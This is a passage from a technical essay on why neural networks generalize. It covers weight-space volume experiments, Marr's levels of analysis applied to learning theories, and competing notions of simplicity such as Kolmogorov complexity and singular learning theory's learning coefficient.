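This result may not extend to image classifiers. In the proof, each column of $W$ is the network's output on a different basis vector, so the inputs are orthogonal. When the activation function is antisymmetric, an infinitely wide random network gives statistically independent outputs on orthogonal inputs. With ReLU, or with inputs that overlap as images do, the outputs are correlated, so a training label carries information about similar images. This is why a Gaussian process can classify MNIST at all. The theorem therefore shows that extra width can ruin random drawing, but not that it usually does. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width improved SGD and left random drawing mostly unaffected.

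Depth has the opposite effect in Alexander and colleagues' model. The probability that a random fit generalizes badly is of order $1/d$ at depth $d$ when the network has no activation function, the weights follow a normalized Gaussian distribution, the measurements are suitable and the true matrix has rank one. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so the volume in weight space concentrates near matrices of the same kind as the true one, and the proof depends on this match.

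In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, drawing weights at random led to worse generalization as width increased and better generalization as depth increased, even with an activation function the theorems don't cover. The researchers list several limits, including that the two theorems use different distributions over weights. The width theorem also fixes the training-loss threshold before the width, so a much stricter threshold might still produce good generalization at any given width.

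### How the gap changes with more data

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) contrasts Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used a method from molecular dynamics with much larger training sets. Yang and colleagues found that in many models most of the low-loss volume had test performance similar to or better than that of well-tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, and studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

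Random guessing is hopeless at that size, so they counted solutions in another way. They used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of networks that get $A$ training images and $Q$ test images right. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, starts by treating $g$ as equal everywhere. It then flips a few weights at a time and accepts each change with probability

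$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $(A',Q')$ are the new scores. After each step it raises the estimate of $g$ at the current scores, which discourages the walk from staying there. When the walk visits all the scores about equally often, the estimate is close to the true $g$ up to a constant factor, and the algorithm continues with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

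When $A$ is at its maximum, the peak of $g$ gives the test accuracy of a typical random fit. These results are for the smallest of the three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST consists of images of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
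| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all the architectures, the advantage of gradient-based training fell from 17–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Full-batch gradient descent usually did at least as well as SGD, so the noise from random batches can't be the source of the advantage.

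Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. The falling gaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Most of the fall came between 30 and 300 images, and from 300 to 600 the gap with SGD widened slightly in three of the six cases. The trend also depends on how the advantage is measured. As a ratio of errors, it grew on MNIST, where random fits made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600, but it shrank on Fashion-MNIST. At 600 images the optimizer still helped in every case.

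Binary networks are also poorly suited to studying the optimizer's contribution. The margin theorems describe weights that grow without limit, but the final weights in a binary network can't grow. Gradients don't apply directly to weights that are either $+1$ or $-1$, so the researchers trained with a method that adapts gradient descent to such weights. The gap therefore compares random drawing with that method, and it could be larger or smaller for ordinary training of continuous weights. Wider networks generally had better random fits here, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, which also suggests that results don't transfer easily between settings.

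### Volumes around trained networks

For larger networks, researchers can start from a trained network and estimate how much volume surrounds it. They usually move away from its weights in a random direction until the network's loss or behavior has changed by more than some threshold, and repeat this for many directions. For a network with $n$ weights, the average of the distances raised to the power of $n$ gives the volume up to a constant factor.

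Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, refined this method and applied it to Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights would land in the region around the trained model where predictions are nearly identical about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ attempts. This doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, which compares a solution's volume with the volumes of other solutions that fit the data, not with the whole weight space.

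Scherlis and Belrose compared the estimated weight-space volumes of two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to do badly on a held-out set of images. The poisoned copy still fitted the ordinary training data, but it generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume. Scherlis and Belrose consider this broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they doubt that training samples solutions exactly by volume. They prefer a weaker version, in which training chooses between large regions by volume but not between points within a region. They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

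In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used correctly labeled data instead of poison. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and measured all the volumes using the training loss on a small subset. One type of network reached 97.7% test accuracy after training on all 60,000 images and 67.5% after training on 60. Networks trained on the full dataset also fit the 60 images, so they also solve the smaller problem. But the volume around them is far smaller than the volume around networks trained on only the 60. As the training set grows, the large regions shrink or disappear faster than the small ones, until the regions around the solutions that generalize better are the largest.

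This explains why a small dataset doesn't produce an excellent classifier. At least with little data, it also counts against the slogan that good solutions fill most of the space. Together with Pakman and colleagues' results, it suggests that with few examples gradient descent finds better solutions than a typical random fit but misses the best ones.

On two other tasks, a two-dimensional classification problem and modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues sometimes found the reverse, with training ending at solutions that had less volume around them than other available solutions. They reply that there may be many such small regions, with a large total volume. That may be true, but their method can't test it. The volume hypothesis concerns the total volume of all solutions with a given test error, and measuring the volume around one trained network doesn't show how many other solutions there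 are. The poisoning experiments have the same weakness, since a small volume around one bad solution doesn't show how much volume all the bad solutions have together.

No experiment has yet made the direct comparison for a large network. Training a large network usually ends before the network fits every example, so "the weights that fit the data" must be defined by a loss threshold, and the result might depend on the threshold chosen. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behavior. Apart from randomness during training, this volume is the probability that training produces the behavior. Comparing it with the volume of weights that already have the behavior would show whether training produces behaviors in proportion to the volume of weights that have them.

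## Marr's levels of analysis applied to learning theories

Experiments comparing gradient descent with Bayesian sampling have had mixed results. One response is that a Bayesian theory doesn't depend on these results, because it describes what an ideal learner would do, while a theory of SGD describes how a real one works. The distinction comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and argued that understanding any information-processing device requires analyzing it at three levels.

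### Marr's three levels

Marr's main example in *Vision* (1982) is a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total, and a refund should cancel the price of the item. The middle level covers representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

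These four expectations don't quite define addition uniquely, though Marr thought they did. A register that took the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would also satisfy all four. Requiring $n$ one-cent items to cost $n$ cents makes addition the only option for prices in whole cents. The lack of uniqueness hardly matters for cash registers, but it matters for learning, because many functions usually fit the training data.

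Marr also worked with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to perceive depth. They published one algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979, and experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something like the second rather than the first. Their computational theory stayed the same, and both algorithms were compatible with it, but the algorithms were still rivals. Sorting theories into levels therefore doesn't remove competition within a level.

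### Training and the trained network

Marr's scheme applies to deep learning twice, because the training process and the trained network are different systems.

| Level | Training process | Trained image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find a function that predicts well on new examples | Name the object in a photograph |
| Algorithmic | Stochastic gradient descent | The features the network detects and how it combines them |
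| Implementation | Software and chips | Individual neurons and connections |

The level at which a component belongs depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) analyze DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. They place its goal of maximizing reward at the computational level and Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, at the algorithmic level. They put the network's architecture and optimizer at the implementation level. When they analyze a convolutional network by itself, however, they place its architecture at the algorithmic level. They expect some readers to disagree with their placements, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage because disagreement brings out hidden assumptions.

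In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out that analyses like that of DQN concern the learning process, which they call "orthogonal" to the question of what a trained network represents or what algorithm it has learned. Without a way to interpret the network, one can say only that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the calculation from input to output. Hamrick and Mohamed note that Poggio proposed adding learning to Marr's levels as a separate level.

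Evidence about the training process can be mistaken for evidence about the trained network, and vice versa. "Neural networks are approximately Bayesian" might mean that training approximates a posterior over weights, as some users of SLT hope, or that a trained network makes Bayesian inferences about its input. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue for Bayesian models in the second sense. A Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction had suggested that the probability of an answer would affect accuracy, even on tasks where it should be irrelevant. They describe 2024 tests in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

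We can infer very little about the posterior over weights from this result. Suppose someone trains a network to predict coin tosses, using many short sequences from coins whose biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After three heads in four tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is a 2/3 chance of heads, which is also the Bayesian answer. Any training method that gets close to the lowest possible loss will produce a network that gives roughly this answer. The prior here describes the coins and the posterior is over the bias of one coin, so neither involves a distribution over the network's weights.

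Ku and colleagues use the training objective as Marr's computational level for the trained model, and compare this to understanding a bird's wing through aerodynamics. This is a reasonable strategy for language models, but it can't explain why an image classifier that fits its training data perfectly generalizes, since every perfect fit meets the objective equally well. A computational theory of learning therefore has to add something to the objective, such as a prior.

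### Where the five families fit

With the training process as the system, each of the five families has a plausible place, but none fits perfectly.

| Theory | Plausible level | Problem with the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel theory | Algorithmic, because it describes how the function changes during training | The final function is also a Bayesian answer |
| Mean-field theory | Algorithmic, because it describes how the neurons change | It differs from a neuron-by-neuron account only in detail |
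| Implicit bias | Algorithmic, because it starts from a specific optimizer | Its theorems identify the problem that the optimizer solves |
| Compression | Computational, because it gives a standard for good solutions | Its bounds don't assume that training aims for short codes |
| Singular learning theory | Computational, because it describes an ideal Bayesian learner | Its central quantity depends on how the network represents functions |

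In the kernel regime, a network that starts with zero output and trains to a perfect fit with a squared loss predicts $k(x)^\top K^{-1}y$ at input $x$. This is also the average prediction of a Bayesian with noiseless labels whose prior over functions is a Gaussian process with covariance $K$. The same formula therefore describes both the result of an algorithm and an ideal solution.

A "level" can refer to how much detail a description includes or to which question it answers. Mean-field theory illustrates the first sense. It uses the distribution of neurons much as physicists use temperature and pressure to describe a bottle of gas, an example Marr also discussed, without tracking each particle. Moving from a cash register's circuits to the reasons it uses addition illustrates the second. Two descriptions of the same motion at different levels of detail can easily conflict, for example if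 the predicted pressure doesn't match what the particles do.

Results about implicit bias connect Marr's top two levels. Woodworth and colleagues start with an algorithm, gradient flow from weights of size $\alpha$, and prove that it minimizes $Q_\alpha$. Marr worked in the opposite order in his cash register example, starting with the goal and then looking for an algorithm. The theorem shows what gradient flow computes but doesn't explain why that would be a good thing to compute.

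SLT is the hardest to place. The posterior looks like a computational account, since Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average if the prior is right. But Marr wanted the computational level to be independent of representation, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on how the model is parameterized. The models $f(x)=wx$ and $f(x)=u^3x$ represent the same functions. If the true function is zero and the excess loss is the square of the coefficient, the first model has loss $w^2$ and $\lambda=1/2$, while the second has loss $u^6$ and $\lambda=1/6$. This dependence on the parameter-function map is much of why SLT is informative about neural networks, but it also means that SLT isn't purely about the problem being solved.

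Marr's top level also includes an argument that the computation is appropriate. For a Bayesian learner, that argument would have to justify the prior, but nobody thinks that a network with random Gaussian weights produced the relation between photographs and their labels. A defender of SLT could reply that its leading terms don't depend on the details of the prior, but that reply works only when there are enough data for those terms to dominate.

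*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains that using a formalism such as Bayes' rule doesn't commit researchers to a level of analysis. Bayes' rule can specify the best solution to a problem, given some inductive biases, or it can describe a procedure that people follow. Researchers use SLT in both ways. They prove theorems about an ideal learner and conjecture that SGD goes through similar stages. They also measure $\lambda$ at the weights of individual trained networks. It makes more sense to assign a level to each of these claims than to SLT as a whole.

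### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology, which they call "roughly analogous" to Marr's implementation, algorithmic and computational levels. The physics is their proposed learning mechanics, which concerns training and its measurable results. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer the features and algorithms inside trained networks. The psychology is the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

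The analogy is rough partly because it combines the two systems. Interpretability researchers mostly study what a trained network does internally, while learning mechanics concerns how training produced that network. An account of how something developed doesn't describe its physical implementation, just as a history of the cash register's design wouldn't explain how its circuits carry digits. Simon and colleagues seem aware of the difference, since they also compare learning mechanics to evolution, which explains how the mechanisms in living things arose.

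Their division is a good argument that interpretability and learning theory can help each other. It doesn't show that the five families of learning theory are complementary, because kernel theory, mean-field theory and the study of implicit bias would all count as physics. Simon and colleagues say that people working on SLT are using different tools to look for the same fundamental mechanics of learning as they are. If so, SLT is at the same level as those three, and its claims about training could compete with theirs.

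### Does a difference in level rule out conflict?

The best way to use Marr's levels to avoid conflict between the theories is to treat the Bayesian posterior as the computational account and SGD as the algorithm. Ku and colleagues define the algorithmic level as the representations and algorithms that *approximate* the ideal solution. By that definition, calling SGD the algorithm for a Bayesian computation implies that SGD approximates the posterior.

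A cash register that never carries gives the right answer for 21 + 15 but prints 32 for 27 + 15. The theory of addition and a description of the register's faulty procedure are at different levels, and both can be accurate. But the claim that this register does addition is still false, and the theory of addition can't explain why it printed 32.

There are cases where gradient descent does exactly what the Bayesian account requires. Take the linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ with a standard Gaussian prior on $w$ and noiseless labels. Draw the starting weights $w_0$ from the prior and run gradient flow to a perfect fit. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs, so the part of $w_0$ perpendicular to all of them never changes. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the inputs span and $\hat w$ the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The final weights are

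$$w=\hat w+(I-P)\,w_0 .$$

This is an exact draw from the posterior. Conditioning on the labels fixes the part of $w$ along the inputs, and under a standard Gaussian prior the rest keeps its prior distribution. With the single training example $x=(1,2)$, $y=2$, the runs end at points scattered along the line $w_1+2w_2=2$ around $(0.4,0.8)$, with the same distribution as the posterior. If the starting weights are ten times smaller than the prior implies, the average is still right but the scatter is ten times too small.

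The match fails in the four-weight model, where $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$. Gradient flow multiplies $u_i$ and divides $v_i$ by the same factor, so the product $u_iv_i$ keeps its starting value. Suppose the prior on all four weights is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the starting weights are again drawn from it. The typical size of $v_2$ is about 0.07 among posterior draws with $w_2$ close to 1, but only about 0.01 after gradient flow to the same $w_2$. The final weights therefore don't follow the posterior, even though the starting weights came from the prior and the fit is perfect.

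The discrepancy in $v_2$ does not by itself affect test error, since different pairs $(u_2,v_2)$ can give the same $w_2$. It would matter for a claim about where training ends in weight space. How accurate the approximation must be therefore depends on the question. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the Bayesian calculation predicted SGD's average error well on clean labels but poorly when some labels were random.

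Ku and colleagues are right that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because departures from the ideal show where other explanations are needed. This is a reason to use the posterior as a benchmark. The claim that a network generalizes *because* the posterior gives more weight to low $\lambda$ is stronger, and it is false if SGD isn't also biased toward low $\lambda$.

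### How closely the levels constrain each other

Marr treated the levels as only partly independent. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) described an earlier version with four levels and called them "nearly independent". For example, a digital computer and a laser with photographic plates can both calculate a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, using completely different algorithms. But he added that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. In *Vision*, he described the levels as loosely coupled and as logically and causally related. He also said that scientists who describe a gas at two levels try to show that the descriptions are consistent, so he did not take consistency for granted.

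Later critics wanted to replace the three levels with something more flexible. Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, argued that the levels can't capture all the kinds of commitment a theory in cognitive science can make. He proposed placing those commitments in a space with several dimensions and asking how theories constrain one another, instead of whether one reduces to another. Bradley Love, in *Levels of Biological Plausibility* (2019), preferred levels of mechanism, where each part of a mechanism may itself be a mechanism with its own parts. Hamrick and Mohamed's move from DQN to the convolutional network inside it is a similar decomposition.

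Danks's proposal suits deep learning theory well. SLT involves at least three commitments: to a Bayesian ideal, to a particular parameter-function map, and to a conjecture about SGD. Someone can accept any of these without the others, so evidence that batch size affects test error constrains the conjecture about SGD but not the theorems.

Defenders of Marr can accept most of this. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue for keeping all three levels because each provides a different perspective on a mechanism and has its own methods. They say the computational perspective shows how a mechanism's environment determines the computations it needs to perform, though the mechanism may fail to perform them. This treats the levels as a division of labor in which researchers can work separately for a while, but their results have to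 fit together if they are to explain the same behavior.

Cognitive scientists have had to work to reconcile Bayesian models with neural networks. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake and colleagues (2026) describe the two as historically in tension and say that researchers who model behavior must often choose between them. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) presents one way to combine them. The researchers first trained a network on tasks sampled from a Bayesian model's prior, which gave it starting weights with similar inductive biases. It could then learn both from a few examples and from large amounts of natural language, whereas standard Bayesian models and standard networks could each do only one of these. The network agreed with the Bayesian model because of this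 extra training, and a network with random starting weights would not have.

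## Rival notions of simplicity

Both Bayesians and people who study gradient descent tend to say that neural networks generalize because they prefer simple functions, but they don't all mean the same thing by "simple". Some mean few weights or small weights, while others mean smooth curves or short computer programs. If which of two functions is simpler depends on the definition, then "networks prefer simple functions" is several claims, and those claims may be rivals.

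### Six notions and what they describe

| Notion | Definition | What it describes | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Number of adjustable weights | A model class | Nothing |
| Weight norm | $\sum_j\theta_j^2$, or its square root | A setting of the weights | Nothing |
| Frequency content | Share of the function's Fourier expansion at high frequencies | A function | How the inputs are encoded |
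| Kolmogorov complexity | Length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function | A function | The programming language |
| Circuit size | Smallest number of logic gates that computes the function | A function of bits | The types of gate allowed |
| Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | Exponent in the law for the volume of low-loss weights near a solution | A setting of the weights | The parameter-function map and the data |

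Of these notions of simplicity, only frequency content, Kolmogorov complexity and circuit size describe functions. Parameter count is the same for every function a network can learn, so it can't explain why the network learns one rather than another. The weight norm can differ between settings that compute the same function. In the toy network $abx$, the settings $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ both compute $6x$, but their sums of squares are 13 and 37. The value of $\lambda$ can change even when the weights don't, as it does in the four-weight model when the inputs stop varying in both directions.

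A property of weight settings can be turned into a property of functions by giving each function the lowest value found among the settings that compute it. This is how a penalty on squared weights favors sparse functions in the four-weight model. But the lowest value depends on the parameter-function map, so the same functions can rank differently in two architectures.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters often substitute Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity. They list a function's outputs in a fixed order, run a standard compression algorithm on the list, and record the size of the dictionary the algorithm builds.

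### Cases where the rankings differ

A function that is simpler than another by frequency can be more complex by program length and circuit size. For example, the parity function of 20 bits, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, has a very short program, and 19 two-input gates can compute it. A random function of the first ten bits that ignores the rest is more complex by both measures. Its table of outputs has 1,024 random bits, which no program can shorten much, and a counting argument shows that most such functions need more than 50 gates. But the random function is simpler by frequency. The Fourier expansion of a function of bits is a sum of parities, where a term's frequency is the number of bits it involves. The parity function therefore lies entirely at the highest possible frequency, 20, while the random function has no frequencies above 10.

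Parameter count and weight norm can also rank models differently by simplicity. To fit the single training example $x=(1,2)$, $y=2$, a linear model that uses only the second input needs a weight of 1. A model that uses both inputs can fit it with weights $(0.4,0.8)$, which lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.8. Adding a parameter can therefore reduce the norm, which is one reason people who explain double descent argue about how to count parameters.

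### Skalse's polynomial learner

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns $\lambda$. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 weights:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The learner in Skalse's example can represent every polynomial of degree four or less, has more weights than it needs, and has an analytic loss, so SLT applies to it. Suppose the only data point is $(1,1)$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit, and most people would guess the constant 1. Skalse says that $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$, because its zero coefficients are products of many weights, and those weights can vary a lot without changing the function. The learner would then tend to learn a complicated function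 and generalize badly, even though it meets SLT's conditions.

The claim about $\lambda$ isn't quite right. If the only data point is $(1,1)$, changing $\theta_1$ always changes the output there, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface and $\lambda=1/2$ at all of them. With five or more distinct inputs, the data determine all five coefficients. Each coefficient then contributes $1/2$ whether its true value is 0 or 1, so $\lambda=5/2$ for all five functions. Only the multiplicity $m$ differs, at 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. There is still more volume around $x^4$, and the ratio of the two volumes grows like $(\log\frac1\epsilon)^4$ as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks. Skalse's conclusion about the learner's bias therefore still holds.

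A smaller example gives a real difference in $\lambda$. The models $ax+b^3$ and $a^3x+b$ both represent exactly the straight lines. When the inputs vary, their learning coefficients are:

| True function | $\lambda$ in $ax+b^3$ | $\lambda$ in $a^3x+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2/3 | 1 |
| The constant 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Since a Bayesian's excess error is about $\lambda/n$, the first model needs about two-thirds as many examples to learn $x$ as to learn the constant, and the reverse is true of the second model. SLT is correct about both models, but it can't predict which will do better on a real problem without an added premise about which functions occur in real problems.

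### The replies

Murfet replied in the comments on Skalse's post that $\lambda$ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a function from scratch, whereas $\lambda$ measures how much more it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, so $\lambda$ depends on the model.

Murfet then separated two puzzles about generalization. The first is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, given classical penalties on the number of parameters. He thought SLT comes close to solving this, apart from open questions about finite data and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about, and he said SLT is far from solving it. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also granted that some readers of introductory posts had come away believing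 SLT had solved the second puzzle.

Murfet did claim some progress on the puzzle. Watanabe's theorems give the expected error of a random draw from the posterior as about $L_0+(\lambda+\nu)/n$, where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. This reduces the puzzle to why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are all low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted this reduction, but thought studying the parameter-function map directly would be more productive.

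Skalse had also written that SLT abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that $\lambda$ is a function of the data distribution, the prior and that map. He is right about $\lambda$, and the example with straight lines depends on it. But the general theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, so they can't show what is special about neural networks.

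Other commenters called the polynomial pathological. One argued that its symmetries are the same everywhere in weight space, whereas neural networks have extra symmetries at simpler functions. (The claim about the polynomial is wrong, since $\theta_2\theta_3=0$ is a cross and $\theta_2\theta_3=1$ is a smooth curve.) A ReLU network with one input computes a chain of straight segments. If two neighboring segments line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends leaves more freedom in the weights. Another commenter imagined a width-4 network learning data generated by a width-3 network. The spare neuron adds freedom, which tends to lower $\lambda$.

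Skalse agreed that his example was artificial and that low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he said this was an additional assumption. The argument about width, for example, explains good performance only if small networks are a good model of whatever produces real data.

Skalse's own explanation needs a similar premise. He says that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity take up exponentially more of a neural network's weight space, and that SGD roughly samples by volume. A commenter pointed out that half of this is true of any simple parameter-function map. One can describe a function by describing the map and then halving the weight space until only the region that computes the function is left. If a random setting of the weights computes $f$ with probability $P(f)$, this takes about $-\log_2P(f)$ bits, so

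$$P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ depends on the map. This prevents complex functions from having large volumes, but it allows simple functions to have tiny ones. Polynomial learners obey the same bound. What needs explaining is why neural networks give large volumes to so many of the simple functions that turn out to be useful.

### Simple in which language?

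Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice of language, though it looks more absolute than $\lambda$. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so switching languages changes every function's complexity by at most the translator's length. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, stresses that this length can be arbitrarily large. For any ordering of a finite list of hypotheses, some universal language ranks them in that order, and no finite amount of data rules out such languages. No language is simplest in itself either, since each one needs a translator to run the others.

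This matters for small problems. A function of seven bits has a table of only 128 outputs, so a translator of a few hundred bits could outweigh every difference in complexity between such functions.

The parameter-function map of a neural network corresponds to the language used to define Kolmogorov complexity. One defender of SLT suggested this comparison to Skalse, arguing that only relative values matter for both measures. The defender conjectured that $\lambda$ might obey something like the translation theorem, so that its values in any two model classes would differ by a bounded amount. Skalse suspected that this would be trivially true, because $\lambda$ has a maximum and a minimum in each class.

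*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) is less relativist and holds that Occam's razor is "objectively" built into Bayesian model comparison. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns less to the one that occurs, and nobody has to add a preference for simplicity by hand. The example with straight lines supports this up to a point. If the data come from the constant 1, the marginal likelihood of $a^3x+b$ exceeds that of $ax+b^3$ by a factor that grows like $n^{1/3}$, which is 10 at $n=1{,}000$ if we ignore constants. Data can therefore favor one "language" over another, but the calculation still needs a prior over each model's weights.

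Muhlstein concludes that all learning starts from an initial guess, and that the good guesses in deep learning come from researchers' earlier experience with architectures and training methods. That seems a plausible reason why networks suit images and text, though it explains how people found good biases without describing what those biases are.

The premise that real problems have simple solutions is also open to doubt. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed for decades to solve a problem, a trivial solution probably relies on superficial cues that will fail on somewhat different data. In 2025, *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, questioned the preference for simplicity more generally in scientific models, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* questioned it in neural networks.

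### Can one number predict generalization?

If networks generalize because they find simple solutions, some measure of simplicity should predict which networks generalize best. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Some measures looked promising, and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) distinguished predicting which of two networks has the lower error from predicting the error of one network. A measure can succeed at the first task and be useless for the second, because applying any increasing function to the measure changes its values but not the ranking.

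Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 images, any labeling is possible, and a learner sees the labels of 500. One algorithm always outputs a particular function $h$ when $h$ fits those labels, and $h$ is correct on all the images, so its error is 0. Another algorithm picks a fitting function at random and also arrives at $h$, but in a case where the remaining labels are unrelated to $h$. Its error is about 1/4, because it gets half of the unseen images wrong. A formula that uses only $h$ and the training set must give the same estimate of the error in both cases, so it is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Their theorem shows that such failures affect a large share of the combinations of algorithm and data distribution.

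Letting the formula depend on the algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity function is either perfect or no better than chance. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a suitable subset of the parity functions, no formula can reliably estimate its error to within 1/4 across all of them.

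These results don't show that any particular measure fails on ordinary images. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, and about whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound should specify which data or algorithms it is for. Skalse made much the same demand of SLT. Judging by its title, the 2025 position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* is no more encouraging about existing measures.

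### How strong the preference has to be

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly networks prefer simple functions. They raised the standard deviation of the random starting weights from 1 to 8, which makes complex functions more likely before training. The networks had ten layers and tanh activations, and the functions took seven bits as input, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

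With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell roughly like $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its LZ complexity. The number of functions grows like $2^K$, so the two effects canceled and the network was about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually started at one. After training, it generalized much worse on simple targets than the network with a standard deviation of 1. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. The strength of a preference for simple functions therefore has to match the growth in the number of functions.

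Changing the starting weights could also affect how training proceeds. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions well without modeling SGD, by combining each function's probability before training with its fit to the data. They found no way to make the preference for simple functions much stronger, so they couldn't test whether a stronger one would be worse.

The experiments on images used a different measure, an estimate of how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. Larger starting weights again led to more complex functions and worse generalization on MNIST and CIFAR10. This supports a general link between simplicity and generalization, but it doesn't show that LZ complexity is the right notion of simplicity for images.

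### One hypothesis or several

The claim that networks prefer simple functions becomes several competing hypotheses only when notions of simplicity rank the functions that fit a training set differently. A constant function is simpler than a random one by frequency, program length and circuit size, so an experiment that compares only such extremes supports all three versions of the claim.

One crude measure of a function's complexity is its entropy, which is highest when exactly half of the inputs give 1. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) kept the entropy of the target functions at its maximum and found that networks still generalized better on targets with lower LZ complexity, so entropy alone can't explain how well networks generalize. Networks also did well on some non-random targets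 with the highest possible LZ complexity, which suggests that LZ complexity isn't a full explanation either.

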